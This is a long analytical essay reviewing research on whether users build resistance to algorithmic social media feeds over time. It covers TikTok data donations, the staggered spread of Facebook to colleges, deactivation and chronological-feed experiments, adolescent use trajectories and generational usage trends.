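If people learn to tune out, TikTok should hold someone's attention less well in their fifth year of use than in their first. If feeds improve faster than people adapt, that person should watch at least as much as before. The obvious test is to compare what the same people watched over several years. Only the companies have complete records, so outside researchers have asked users to share their own.

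### Viewing histories that TikTok users donated

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) draws on records of 9.2 million video views since July 2020. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and TikTok's copy lists the videos a user has watched and when each one started. In early 2022, 347 people donated their files for up to $20 each, through a website the researchers built that first removed private messages and other identifying details.

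The files do not record how long someone watched each video, so the researchers inferred it from the gap before the next video started. They treated any gap longer than 105 seconds as a break. They counted each donor's first recorded day on the app as day 1 and followed the group's averages over 120 days of use.

| Average per donor | Day 1 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched in a day | 107 | Over 200 after day 80 |
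| Minutes watched in a day | 29 | Over 50 after day 120 |
| Share of strangers' videos watched to the end | About 45% | About 45% |

These donors showed no sign of losing interest. They finished 45% of their videos both on day 1 (about 48 of 107) and after day 80 (about 90 of 200 a day), and they liked a growing share of what they saw. Zannettou and colleagues had expected people to finish a larger share as TikTok's recommendations adapted to their tastes, and were surprised that they did not. One possible explanation they give is that TikTok mixes in videos people will skip, because an unpredictable supply of good ones keeps them scrolling. Another is that people with limited time become choosier, which would hide any improvement in the recommendations.

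The study covers months, not years. Only 26% of donors had 120 days of use on record, though the same rise appeared among those donors alone. Day 1 was also not necessarily a donor's first day on TikTok. The average donor already followed 40 accounts that day, so at least some had used the app before. Others may have just joined and been excited by its novelty.

The method could also have produced a rise even if most users were losing interest, because the researchers left out days on which a donor watched nothing. Someone who opened TikTok every day in spring but only once a week by autumn would appear just as interested, provided they watched as much as before on the days they opened it.

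Recruitment is a bigger problem. Zannettou and colleagues accepted only people who were still active on TikTok, so their sample excludes anyone who had lost interest and quit, as they acknowledge.

*SILC* (2026), a paper on delivering short videos more efficiently, uses longer viewing histories, collected from 100 regular TikTok users between November 2023 and September 2024. Each history covered between 170 and 450 days, and the average user saw 332 videos a day. The earlier donors watched far fewer, but they were different people, so the gap does not show that viewing rose between the two studies. The longest histories could show whether one person's early rise continues into a second year.

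### Staying longer or coming back more often

People can watch more without being hooked, so Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) combined a survey with donated viewing histories in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*. They surveyed 1,590 TikTok users in the United States, Britain and Europe. Their six-question scale, adapted from one written for Facebook, asks about symptoms such as withdrawal, relapse and conflict with the rest of life. They classed 27% of respondents as "highly likely addicted". Of all respondents, 107 donated viewing histories that met the researchers' standards.

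| | Less likely addicted | Moderately likely | Highly likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time per day | 50 minutes | 62 minutes | 87 minutes |
| Time before returning to the app | About 9 hours | 4 to 5 hours | 4 to 5 hours |
| Length of a session | 8.1 minutes | 7.9 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Share of videos watched to the end | 29% | 31% | 29% |

The people who reported the most trouble came back about twice as often as the least troubled group, but they stayed no longer per visit than anyone else and were no more likely to finish a video. This looks more like a habit of checking the app than an unusual weakness for the videos. The earlier study could have missed a growing habit, since a person's reaction to each video could stay the same for years while they opened the app more and more.

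The 27% figure is much higher than the 2% of Instagram users whom Anderson and Wood found to be at risk of addiction, but the surveys covered different apps and age groups. Yang and colleagues also used a low threshold, counting anyone who gave at least the middle answer to four of the six questions or who agreed that they were addicted. The donors in the three groups differed in age and sex, which may explain some of the differences in the table.

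Viewing histories were a poor guide to who felt addicted. A model the researchers trained on donors' viewing patterns identified fewer than half of those classed as highly likely to be addicted. A rise or fall in someone's viewing time is therefore weak evidence that they have become addicted or recovered.

These donors finished 29–31% of videos, compared with 45% in the earlier study. But the two teams recruited different people and calculated the share differently, and the videos may have become longer, so the gap isn't good evidence that TikTok users have become harder to please. Yang and colleagues also report that TikTok supplies only the last 180 days of viewing, so a researcher who wants a five-year record has to ask the same people for their files at least ten times.

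### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Researchers cannot tell from donated histories what would have happened to the same people without the app. Facebook's early growth allows a comparison between students with and without access, because the company opened the site to one set of colleges at a time, starting with Harvard in February 2004, before opening it to the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) worked out when 775 colleges got access, partly from archived copies of Facebook's front page. They matched the dates to a national health survey with more than 430,000 responses from students.

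The method compares changes in depression rates between colleges that have just gained access to Facebook and colleges still waiting for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of students at one college report depression before Facebook arrives and 24% do so afterwards. At a college still waiting, the share rises from 22% to 23% over the same months. The estimated effect of Facebook is then 3 percentage points (4 − 1). This estimate is right only if, without Facebook, the rate would have changed by the same amount at both colleges.

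Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That is a small effect, roughly equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%.

They then asked whether the harm faded as students gained experience. In spring 2006, a first-year student at Harvard had spent one full semester with Facebook, while a final-year student had spent more than three. Harm grew with exposure over the five semesters they could measure, and they estimate that five semesters raised a student's chance of a depression diagnosis by about 32%. The pattern held when they compared only students who took the survey at the same college at the same time, so differences between colleges can't explain it.

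One weakness is that students with more exposure tended to be older. The researchers adjusted for age and year of study, but they found smaller effects among first-years and younger students. If Facebook harms older students more, some of the apparent growth in the effect is due to age.

In *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), Dean Eckles, a researcher who previously worked for Facebook and Twitter, criticises Braghieri and colleagues' main estimate of Facebook's effect on students' mental health. The colleges that got Facebook first were mostly elite universities, while the last group included many community colleges. Students at the elite universities already reported worse mental health, and the gap was about as large as the estimated effect of Facebook. Without the first group of colleges, the estimate falls to 0.059 and is no longer statistically significant. Braghieri and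 colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could bias the estimate downwards, because those students had used Facebook longest. Eckles did not assess their comparison of students within the same college, which avoids the problem of comparing different colleges.

Even if the result is sound, it concerns harm more than attention. In 2004 and 2005, Facebook had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content. Braghieri and colleagues think the site hurt students mainly by inviting unflattering comparisons with their classmates, and they found little sign that it disrupted students' lives by taking up too much time. They also cite evidence that students' use of the site did not increase much over the period, so harm appears to have grown while use stayed about the same. Students did not learn to cope within two and a half years, but the study cannot show whether a feed's pull on them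 would have weakened. The researchers also warn that users might learn to limit the harm over many years.

### Children whose use rises, holds steady or falls

Studies of adolescents cover more years than the donated histories. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (2025), by Yunyu Xiao and colleagues, used data from a study that has followed American children since they were about ten. The 4,285 children answered questions on addictive use in three successive yearly surveys, and a statistical model grouped those whose answers followed similar paths. *Screentime Addictive Behaviors in Children Common, Tied to Later Suicidality* (2025), in Psychiatric News, gives the size of the groups.

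*The course of problematic social media use in young adolescents* applied a similar method to an earlier group of adolescents. Salerno, Fortunato and colleagues (2025), in *Social support and social comparison tendencies*, surveyed 403 students at two Italian high schools four times over seven months and had them copy down the hours their phones recorded on Instagram and TikTok. Two more studies, *Adolescent screen time, anxiety/depression, and alcohol/e-cigarette use* and *Associations of adolescent social media use trajectories with spatial and verbal memory*, followed children's hours on social media but did not measure addiction.

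| Study | What it tracked | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Addictive social media use | 59% low, 31% increasing, 10% high |
| Xiao and colleagues | Addictive phone use | About 25% low, 25% increasing, nearly 50% high |
| *The course of problematic social media use in young adolescents* | Problematic social media use | 37% low, 16% steadily high, 47% split between a second low group and one that rose and then fell |
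| Salerno and colleagues | Social media addiction, with hours of use | 58% low, 26% steadily high, 16% heavy users with moderate addiction scores |
| *Adolescent screen time, anxiety/depression, and alcohol/e-cigarette use* | Hours on social media | 43% under one hour a week, 44% rising slowly to about 7, 14% reaching 19 to 25 |
| *Associations of adolescent social media use trajectories with spatial and verbal memory* | Hours on social media | 55% little or none, 39% low but increasing, 6% high and increasing |

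Only one of these groups gives the first view much support. In the study of young adolescents, the group that began with the most problems and the most frequent use got worse after the first survey and then improved, and its members also used social media less often. They may have learned to manage their use, but they may also have grown out of it or answered the first surveys at an unusually bad time.

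Small groups of children who improved could be missing from the other studies, because researchers choose how many groups the model should find. Salerno and colleagues tried four groups, which fitted their data better, but they settled on three because the fourth was so small. The model placed anyone whose path differed from the common ones in the nearest group.

In the American study, addictive use of social media or phones began to rise at about age 11 for nearly a third of the children. That is early in their use of these apps, and the same years bring puberty, a new school and often a first phone, so it is unclear from this study whether exposure or growing up caused the rise.

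Children whose addictive use of social media increased had about twice the risk of suicidal behaviour of those whose addictive use stayed low. Total screen time at the start of the study was not linked to that risk. The study does not show that addictive use caused the difference, because children who were already unhappy may have turned to their phones.

Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Addictive Use of Social Media, Not Total Time* quotes one of the statements put to the children: "I feel the need to use social media apps more and more." A child who agrees may be getting less from each session than before and making up for it with more sessions, which addiction researchers call tolerance. On this account, a weaker response to each video drives people to watch more, whereas the first view takes a weaker response as a sign that they are escaping the feed's hold.

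### A frozen feed

Even complete ten-year logs that included everyone who quit would be hard to interpret, because feeds change while people use them. In the months when the TikTok donors watched more, the app was collecting more data on each of them, and its engineers could change the recommendations. Only the company that runs a feed can hold its recommendation system fixed.

A company could save a copy of its ranking models and app design and give it to a random group of users for five years, while everyone else received the usual updates. The saved models would still recommend new videos and react to what each person had just watched, but engineers would not retrain the models or redesign the app for this group. The company would keep removing illegal and dangerous posts. It would count people who quit as watching for zero minutes, so that departures could not raise the average.

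| Viewing on the frozen feed | Viewing on the updated feed | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | People adapt faster than the feed improves, as the first view holds |
| Falls | Holds steady or rises | People adapt, but the feed keeps ahead of them, as the second view holds |
| Holds steady | Rises | People do not adapt, so every improvement adds to their viewing |
| Holds steady | Holds steady | People neither tire of the feed nor respond to improvements |

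A frozen feed would have its own flaw, because people might watch less as the recommendations became stale, even if they themselves had not changed. LinkedIn updates its ranking model every day, partly because a model that is no longer trained soon falls behind what people are posting. After five years, TikTok's saved models would contain no information about new performers, songs or slang.

The company could correct for this by staggering people's entry, much as Facebook opened to different colleges at different times. It would start a random set of new members on a chronological feed and move some of them to the frozen feed each year. In the fifth year, people who had joined the app on the same day would all be using the same stale system and would differ only in how long they had used it. If those with five years' experience watched for 30 minutes a day and those with one year watched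 for 45, the extra four years would have cut viewing by a third. The habits that Allcott and colleagues measured level off within months, so a year should be long enough for both groups to form them.

The company could then test what kind of adaptation had occurred by pausing the feed for a fortnight for some of the experienced users. If they came back watching 45 minutes, they had been habituated, and the habituation had worn off during the pause. If they came back watching 30 minutes, they had either learned something lasting or changed their tastes.

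Feeds made entirely of AI-generated video would suit this test especially well. Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's Sora app both opened in autumn 2025, so nobody had years of experience with such a feed. A company could also keep the video generator unchanged, whereas it cannot control what millions of people upload to TikTok. Downloads of a new app mostly measure curiosity. To learn whether interest lasted, researchers would need to know how long the people who joined in the first month were watching a year later, counting those who had left as zero.

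Facebook has withheld ads from a random group of users since 2013, so a company can keep an experiment running for many years. A frozen feed would probably cost the company more, since the people on it might switch to rivals. Rivals would also complicate the result, because someone on TikTok's frozen feed could spend the same five years on Instagram's updated one, learning there to skip videos or getting used to better ones. The researchers would need some participants to let them record use of every app on their phones, as participants did in Allcott and colleagues' experiment.

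## What happens when users lose the feed or its algorithm

Researchers have many times taken a feed away from people for a few weeks, which is easier than running a frozen feed for five years. They pay people to leave an app, or they switch off its personalised ranking, and compare them with people who carry on as before.

If years of use had made people resistant to an optimised feed, replacing it with posts in time order should hardly change how long they stay. A large drop would mean the ranking had still been keeping them there longer.

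Taking away the whole app is a less precise test of capture, because even a user whom no algorithm can capture may miss her cousin's photographs or her running club's notices. Her use after the experiment is better evidence. Someone who was using Facebook as much as she wanted should return to her old level of use, while someone who was partly following a habit may use it less afterwards.

### Four weeks without Facebook in 2018

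For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks ending just after the American midterm elections of November 2018. Two of them, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, later worked on the phone experiment that produced the 31% estimate.

Researchers used Facebook ads to recruit 2,743 people who spent more than 15 minutes a day on Facebook, and asked each for the smallest payment they would accept to leave for four weeks. They kept the 61% who asked for less than $102. They paid a randomly chosen part of this group $102 to stay away for four weeks, while the rest deactivated for only 24 hours. More than 90% of the paid group stayed away as agreed.

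Leaving Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People reported spending more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time online overall. They also reported that they did not replace Facebook with other social media.

After people deactivated Facebook, their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations (SD) on an index that combined answers about happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. The researchers put this at 25–40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help courses and therapy. However, people's knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 SD. About 80% said that deactivating had been good for them, but the group also became more likely to think that people would miss Facebook if they used it less.

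The researchers kept only people who asked for less than $102, which left out those most attached to Facebook, whose attention it may also hold most strongly. Among participants, the effects did not differ consistently between those who had asked for more and those who had asked for less. This is weak evidence that the effects would have been similar for the people left out.

### Leaving Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election

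Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, report a much larger experiment, run with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. Eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta, but the academics took no pay from it and had the final say over the analysis and text.

The analysis covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app being studied. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the app for six weeks, and the others $25 to stay off it for only the first week. The results therefore show the effect of five extra weeks away. During those five weeks, 15–20% of the six-week group used the app on a typical day, compared with about 90% of the one-week group.

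| | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Change in an index of happiness, depression and anxiety | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |
| New position of someone who started at the 50th percentile | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |
| Size compared with the average psychological intervention (0.27 SD) | 22% | 15% |
| Group with the clearest gain | People aged 35 and over | Women aged 18 to 24 (+0.111 SD) |

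The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 61 outcomes, and they had not planned the comparisons by age and sex in advance. On Instagram, the effect on every group other than young women was less than half as large and could have been zero.

Critics of the alarm about social media think these effects are tiny. After a post on X called the findings "shocking", Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, replied that the experiment had found little evidence of harm. The magazine has a good case, since the average effects are equivalent to about 4 in 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

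But small gains in mood don't show that there was little capture. A feed could keep someone an hour longer than she intended each day without changing her mood, if the hour was merely dull. Mood and capture may also be largely unrelated. Heavy users didn't gain measurably more from leaving than light users in either experiment, which is hard to explain if time on the app causes the harm.

Felton (2026) objects to small-scale trials for a different reason. In most of them, one person leaves social media while her friends stay, but critics of social media worry about what happened when nearly all American teenagers joined. One reason to take this objection seriously is that students would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok together. There is also some evidence from 2004 and 2005, when whole colleges gained access to Facebook. The estimated harm to students' mental health was about 40% larger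 than the gain from leaving Facebook in 2020. But this evidence is weak because the estimate is disputed and covers only students.

Studies without a randomised comparison group find much larger benefits. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, 295 young adults chose to cut back on social media for a week, and their depression symptoms fell by 24.8% and their anxiety symptoms by 16.1%. Because they had volunteered, they probably expected to feel better. They may also have started out feeling unusually bad and would have improved anyway. Without a similar group that carried on as usual, there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from either cause.

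### Where the freed time goes

The 2018 participants said they had spent the time they freed up on offline activities. In 2020, more than a quarter of the participants let the researchers track the apps on their phones, so the researchers could measure where the time went. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram freed up 20 minutes a day, and people spent all of it on other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and web browsers.

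Goodman and colleagues found a larger shift to offline activities when they paid a representative sample of users to cut down. About 39% of the time cut from Facebook and 29% of that cut from Instagram went offline. Among apps, games gained the most time from Facebook, and YouTube gained the most from Instagram. The researchers worked for Meta in the antitrust case, and Meta had an interest in showing that its users have many alternatives. But the tracking in the 2020 experiment also shows people moving to a wide range of apps.

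People who lose Facebook can still use other optimised feeds. The small change in mood in 2020 reflects the difference between using Facebook and using whatever people replaced it with, which often included a rival's feed. Their phone time may have fallen so little because they wanted something to scroll through and any app would do. If so, getting tired of one app would not protect them from the next.

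### Blocking the internet on the phone

One way round this problem is to block every feed on the phone at once. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, asked iPhone users to install an app that cut off mobile internet for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. A second group started the block two weeks later and served as a comparison until then.

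The researchers measured sustained attention with a test in which pictures fade slowly into one another. People press a key for the common kind of picture and hold back for the rare kind, which is hard to do for several minutes without the mind wandering. After two weeks without mobile internet, people's scores improved by as much as they usually decline over ten years of ageing, or about a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and people with ADHD.

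Symptoms of depression also improved, by more than antidepressants typically achieve in trials. The effect size of 0.56 is relative to how much individuals' scores changed over the two weeks, rather than how much people differ from one another. That can make an effect look larger, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 0.060 SD from the Facebook experiment.

Participants' attention improved a good deal when they lost the distractions on their phones, which suggests they had not learned to ignore them. The block also removed email, news, maps and games, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from losing feeds. Taking part was also hard. McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* reports that only 57% of participants installed the blocker and only a quarter stayed offline for the full two weeks.

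Cutting down without a blocker is even harder. Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes four studies, reported in 2026, of young adults who used social media for nearly three hours a day. Researchers asked some of them to stay under 30 minutes a day. Of the 346 people in these groups who provided later data, only 10% stayed under the limit in at least one week. In the fourth study, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half still missed the target on all 21 days, and only two people met it every day.

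Well-being did not improve in any of the four studies, but almost nobody cut down enough to test whether it would. The failure to cut down is more interesting. In 2018, people who received $102 stayed off Facebook for four weeks, so long-time users can stop when they have a strong enough reason. Those who think feeds have little hold on users would say that the young adults simply did not want to use social media less. Those who think habit keeps people on feeds would say that they did want to, at least when they signed up, but that habit prevented them. To tell which explanation is right, the researchers would need to know what the participants had hoped to do.

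### Turning off the personalised ranking

Experiments that change the feed while people stay on the app address the question of resistance more directly. In one that Meta allowed, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The data run from September to December 2020, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. Users with the time-ordered feeds spent substantially less time on the apps and were less active there.

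By 2020 Facebook had been ranking posts for more than a decade. If its users had become immune to the ranking, removing it would have had little effect on them. Instead, people left sooner when their feeds were ordered by time, which is some of the best evidence against strong resistance. But the time-ordered feeds also contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, which may be why people left sooner.

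Two teams have run similar tests on TikTok, which has to let Europeans turn off personalisation under the Digital Services Act. *For you vs. for everyone* (2025) followed 88 users through a week on their normal feed and then a week on a less personalised one. In the second week, people opened TikTok less often, spent less time there and felt more in control of their use, but they also enjoyed it less.

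Everyone in this study had the normal week first, and there was no comparison group, so some of the drop could be due to people cutting down because they had to report their use every day. Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, ran a larger test with 612 people in the European Union. Two weeks without personalisation reduced problematic use of TikTok but had no measurable effect on mental health. People also felt that the app responded less to their preferences. In their separate American survey of 500 people, those who felt that TikTok responded to them more also reported better moods.

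The loss of enjoyment is good evidence for the sceptics who think most people get roughly the feed they want. Personalisation finds videos people like, and a less personal feed is a worse product. The gain in self-control is evidence for their opponents, who think personalisation makes it harder to stop watching. Both effects can occur in the same person, who may laugh more at a personalised feed and also stay for half an hour after the videos have stopped being funny.

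To separate the two, researchers could ask each person at the end of the less personalised fortnight to choose, a week ahead, which feed to have for the following month. People who felt they had lost something of value would choose the personalised feed, while those who had been glad of the extra control would keep the less personalised one, even though they enjoyed it less from moment to moment.

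### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All these experiments took the feed or its algorithm away from people who already had it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the reverse, giving the algorithm to people who had not been using it. X let its users choose between the default algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, so the researchers did not need the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished.

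Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the time-ordered one. After random assignment, about half of the first group lost the algorithm and about half of the second gained it.

| Change compared with people who kept their old feed | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Priority given to conservative policy issues | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD |
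| Belief that the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD |

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects, whereas all the effects of switching it on were significant. Of the people who gained the algorithm, 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the time-ordered feed. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and far fewer from news organisations. Opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, and party loyalty did not change in either direction.

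The right-hand column shows that experienced users of the algorithm hardly changed when they lost it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this was because the algorithm had already changed whom people followed, rather than because they were resistant to it. People who gained the algorithm during the experiment became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then have appeared in their time-ordered feeds too. The researchers estimate that these feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, although this figure comes from the few hundred people who let a browser extension record what they saw.

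If switching off an algorithm produces no measurable change, the algorithm may have stopped affecting people, or its effects may have lasted after it was removed. Either could explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in political attitudes when they turned off Meta's ranking in 2020.

The result for engagement is clearer, because it fell a little when people lost the algorithm. It fell by less than it rose among people who gained the algorithm, which would fit the idea that the algorithm's effect weakens with experience. However, the plausible ranges for the two changes overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

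The people who gained the algorithm were also unusual. They were older and better educated than the others, and most had presumably chosen to turn the ranking off. When the researchers put them back on the algorithm, they used X more and their opinions moved. This supports the distinction between limiting one's use of a feed and learning to resist it, though people who choose a time-ordered feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

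### What people do when the feed comes back

After an experiment ends, people are free to use the app as they did before. Several teams have checked whether they do.

| Experiment | What people went without | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Facebook for four weeks | A month later, 23% less than the comparison group by people's own estimates, but 8% less and not statistically significant where the phone had recorded it |
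| Castelo and colleagues, published 2025 | Mobile internet for two weeks | Two weeks later, 265 minutes of screen time a day, compared with 314 before and 161 during the block |
| Douyin, reported 2022 | Personalised recommendations for four weeks | Significantly less than the comparison group |
| Douyin, reported 2022 | Douyin itself for four weeks | No significant change |

The results from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, come from *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022). The plan for the experiment, *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, was to recruit 750 people and divide them equally between the two conditions and a comparison group.

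Lasting reductions in use fit the idea of a habit stock, which would run down while people are away and leave them wanting the app less when they return. In the mobile internet experiment, people kept about a third of the reduction two weeks later (49 of 153 minutes), which is close to what Allcott and colleagues found when they paid people to use their phones less. If habit accounted for that much of long-standing owners' phone use, it had persisted despite their experience.

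The evidence from Facebook is weaker than the headline figure suggests. People who have just been paid to stay away may report what they think they ought to be doing, and the recorded fall in use was about a third as large as the reported fall. The researchers did find a small lasting effect that does not depend on memory. Nine weeks after the experiment, 5% of the people who had left for four weeks still had deactivated accounts, compared with 2.5% of those who had left for a day.

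People may also have learned something from their time away. The researchers asked participants how much they would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for a second four weeks, once before the first four weeks and once after. The price rose among people who had used Facebook in between, partly because Thanksgiving was coming, and fell among people who had been away. The difference between the groups was $14 to $18, or about 14%. Allcott and colleagues point out that someone who understood her own habit would have expected to want Facebook less after a break and named a lower price from the start. So people either misjudged how their desire for Facebook would change or discovered that life without it was better than they had thought.

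Some also came back with new rules. They told interviewers that they now looked only at their Facebook groups and avoided the news feed, or that they had deleted the app from their phones and used Facebook only on a computer. People who need such deliberate limits do not seem to have become immune to the feed.

The Douyin results are hard to fit into this account. If time away weakens the habit, the people who gave up Douyin should have shown the largest lasting fall, but they showed none. They also reported worse mental health, the opposite of what the Facebook experiments found. Perhaps a habit weakens more when someone opens the app as usual and finds it dull than when they don't open it at all. Consistent with this, people on the less personalised Douyin ended up with a lower opinion of it. But with about 250 people in each group, chance could also explain some of the contrast.

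A German experiment on smartphones supports the same conclusion. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* reports that people who used their phones for an hour less each day for a week kept more of the benefit four months later than people who gave them up entirely for that week. Cutting down gives people daily practice at stopping, which they don't get by staying away entirely.

### From a few weeks to several years

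All of this evidence concerns short absences. The five extra weeks in the 2020 experiment were longer than the break from social media in any earlier randomised study that Allcott and colleagues found. The next large project, *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025), will cover 23 countries, but its planned reduction in use lasts only two weeks.

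A short experiment can show that a feed affects its current users, but not whether it used to affect them more. Suppose that turning off an algorithm cuts viewing time by 20% among people in their fifth year on an app. They have adapted if turning it off in their first year would have cut their viewing time by more than that.

| Fall in viewing in the first year | Fall in viewing in the fifth year | What has happened to the algorithm's pull |
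|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | It has halved |
| 20% | 20% | It has not changed |
| 10% | 20% | It has doubled |

An experiment that includes only fifth-year users would measure 20% in all three cases. So the substantial drop in time that Guess and colleagues found rules out complete resistance, but people could still have become much harder or much easier to hold.

Meta knows when each user joined, so it could compare long-standing and recent members using the data it already has from 2020. That would take little effort and be worth doing, but the long-standing group would be missing everyone who had quit.

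A better follow-up would track everyone who joined an app in a given year, including those who later quit. Each year, the company would switch off the algorithm for a random sample of them for eight weeks and compare their viewing with that of the rest, counting anyone who had quit as zero. In 2031, it could compare the effect on people who joined in 2026 with the effect on people who had just joined, since both groups would lose the same algorithm in the same weeks. If viewing fell by 40% among the newcomers and 20% among the 2026 group, experience with the feed would be the most likely reason for the difference, although people who join an app in its early years may differ from those who join later.

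Such a design would still miss what the X experiment showed, because eight weeks without an algorithm do not undo the follows, tastes and routines people acquired while they had it. Measuring those effects would require keeping some members off the algorithm from the day they joined. It would also be worth asking participants in the 2020 experiment how much they use Facebook and Instagram today. If six weeks away in 2020 still affected their use in 2026, the habit would be far more persistent than the phone experiment suggested.

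## Do younger generations handle feeds better?

Someone born in 2008 may have watched short videos on a parent's phone before starting school, while someone born in 1968 first used an optimised feed in middle age. If experience builds resistance, and people learn best when young, the younger person should be better at resisting feeds. But the two also differ in age, so a fair test has to compare generations at the same age.

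### Has social media use peaked?

A Financial Times column that The Irish Times reprinted in 2025 made the best-known case that people are turning away from feeds. It used an analysis by the market research company GWI of the online habits of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries. Across the developed world, people aged 16 and over spent an average of 2 hours 20 minutes a day on social platforms at the end of 2024, almost 10% less than in 2022. Use fell most among teenagers and people in their twenties, who had been the heaviest users. The exception was North America, where use was still rising and by 2024 was 15% higher than in Europe.

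The column attributes the fall to worse platforms, where strangers' videos and AI-generated clips have displaced posts from friends. If so, people may have cut back without learning to resist feeds. GWI also found that more people than in 2014 open the apps reflexively to fill spare time, while the shares who use them to keep up with friends, express themselves or meet people have fallen by more than a quarter. People may therefore be spending less time on social media while using it more out of habit.

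Other sources disagree about whether use has fallen. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* uses GWI's own surveys but adds video platforms. *From apps to AI search* (2025), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, covers everything people do online. *Has Social Media Usage Really Peaked?*, a blog post by the media agency the7stars, cites IPA Touchpoints, a British survey based on week-long diaries. For the United States, S&P Global's *Social media in the US is still driven by a generational divide* (2025) reports a survey of 2,500 adults, and Apptopia's *Americans’ Social App Usage Is Up. Its Share of Screen Is not* (2026) uses records from a panel of people's devices.

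| Source | What it counts | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWI, in The Irish Times | Social platforms, developed countries | Survey questions | 2 h 20 min a day at the end of 2024, down almost 10% since 2022 |
| GWI, in DataReportal | Social and video platforms, 54 large economies | Survey questions | 18 h 36 min a week in 2025, or about 2 h 39 min a day |
| IPA Touchpoints, in the7stars | Social media, UK | Diary | 1.54 hours a day in 2025, up from 1.29 a year earlier |
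| Ofcom | All time online, UK, excluding TV sets | Recorded use | 4 h 30 min a day in 2025, up 10 minutes in a year |
| S&P Global | Social media, US | Survey questions | 2.4 hours a day in 2025, down from 2.7 in 2023 |
| Apptopia | Social apps, US | Recorded use | Up 5.5% in the second quarter of 2026, after a monthly high of 2.91 hours a day in March |

Much of the conflict comes from how sources define social media. GWI classes YouTube as a video platform, not a social one. DataReportal puts time on social networks such as Facebook and X at just over an hour a day, and at more than two and a half hours when it adds sites such as YouTube and TikTok. Suppose someone spent 60 minutes a day on Facebook and 30 on YouTube in 2022, then 40 on Facebook and 60 on YouTube in 2024. Under GWI's definition, her social media use fell by a third, but her time on optimised feeds rose from 90 minutes to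 100.

Ofcom's total, by contrast, is too broad, because it includes maps, messages and shopping. The extra ten minutes a day may have gone to those instead of feeds, though some probably went to feeds. Ofcom's *Online Nations Report 2025* (2025) shows time on YouTube rising from 47 to 51 minutes a day, excluding viewing on television sets.

People also estimate their own use poorly. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, the lasting fall in use that people reported was nearly three times the fall their phones recorded. Someone who has come to think of scrolling as a waste of time may report less of it without having cut down. Diaries should reduce this error, but the Touchpoints figures rose by almost 20% in one year, a change so large that people may have changed what they wrote down as well as what they did.

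### What the young are doing in 2026

S&P Global found that the average for American adults fell between early 2023 and September 2025, but that Gen Z adults went from 4.5 hours a day to 5.1. Gen Z usually means people born from 1997 onwards, so the group gained about two birth years between the surveys. Newcomers alone are unlikely to explain the rise. If nine birth years had stayed at 4.5 hours, the two new ones would have needed an average of 7.8 hours to lift the whole group to 5.1:

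(9 × 4.5 + 2 × 7.8) / 11 ≈ 5.1

If the figures are right, people who were already adults in 2023 were using social media more after another two years of experience, the opposite of what the first view predicts. But Gen Z adults were only part of the 2,500 people surveyed, and S&P Global advises using the data only for general trends.

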